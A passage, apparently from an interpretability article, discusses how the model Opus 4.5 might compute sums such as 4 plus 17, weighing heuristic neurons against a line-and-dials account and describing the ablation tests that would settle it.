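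This is more structure than a single layer of rules for possible answers would have, but it doesn't show how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21. Neurons for ranges and last digits could do it, as could the line and dials that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose. Number words were also among the concepts for which swaps worked worst, possibly because the model handles small numbers partly outside the J-space. To find out whether Opus 4.5 adds with a bag of heuristics, researchers would have to trace the neurons that produce the 21, switch some off and predict which other sums fail, as Nikankin and colleagues did in Llama3-8B.
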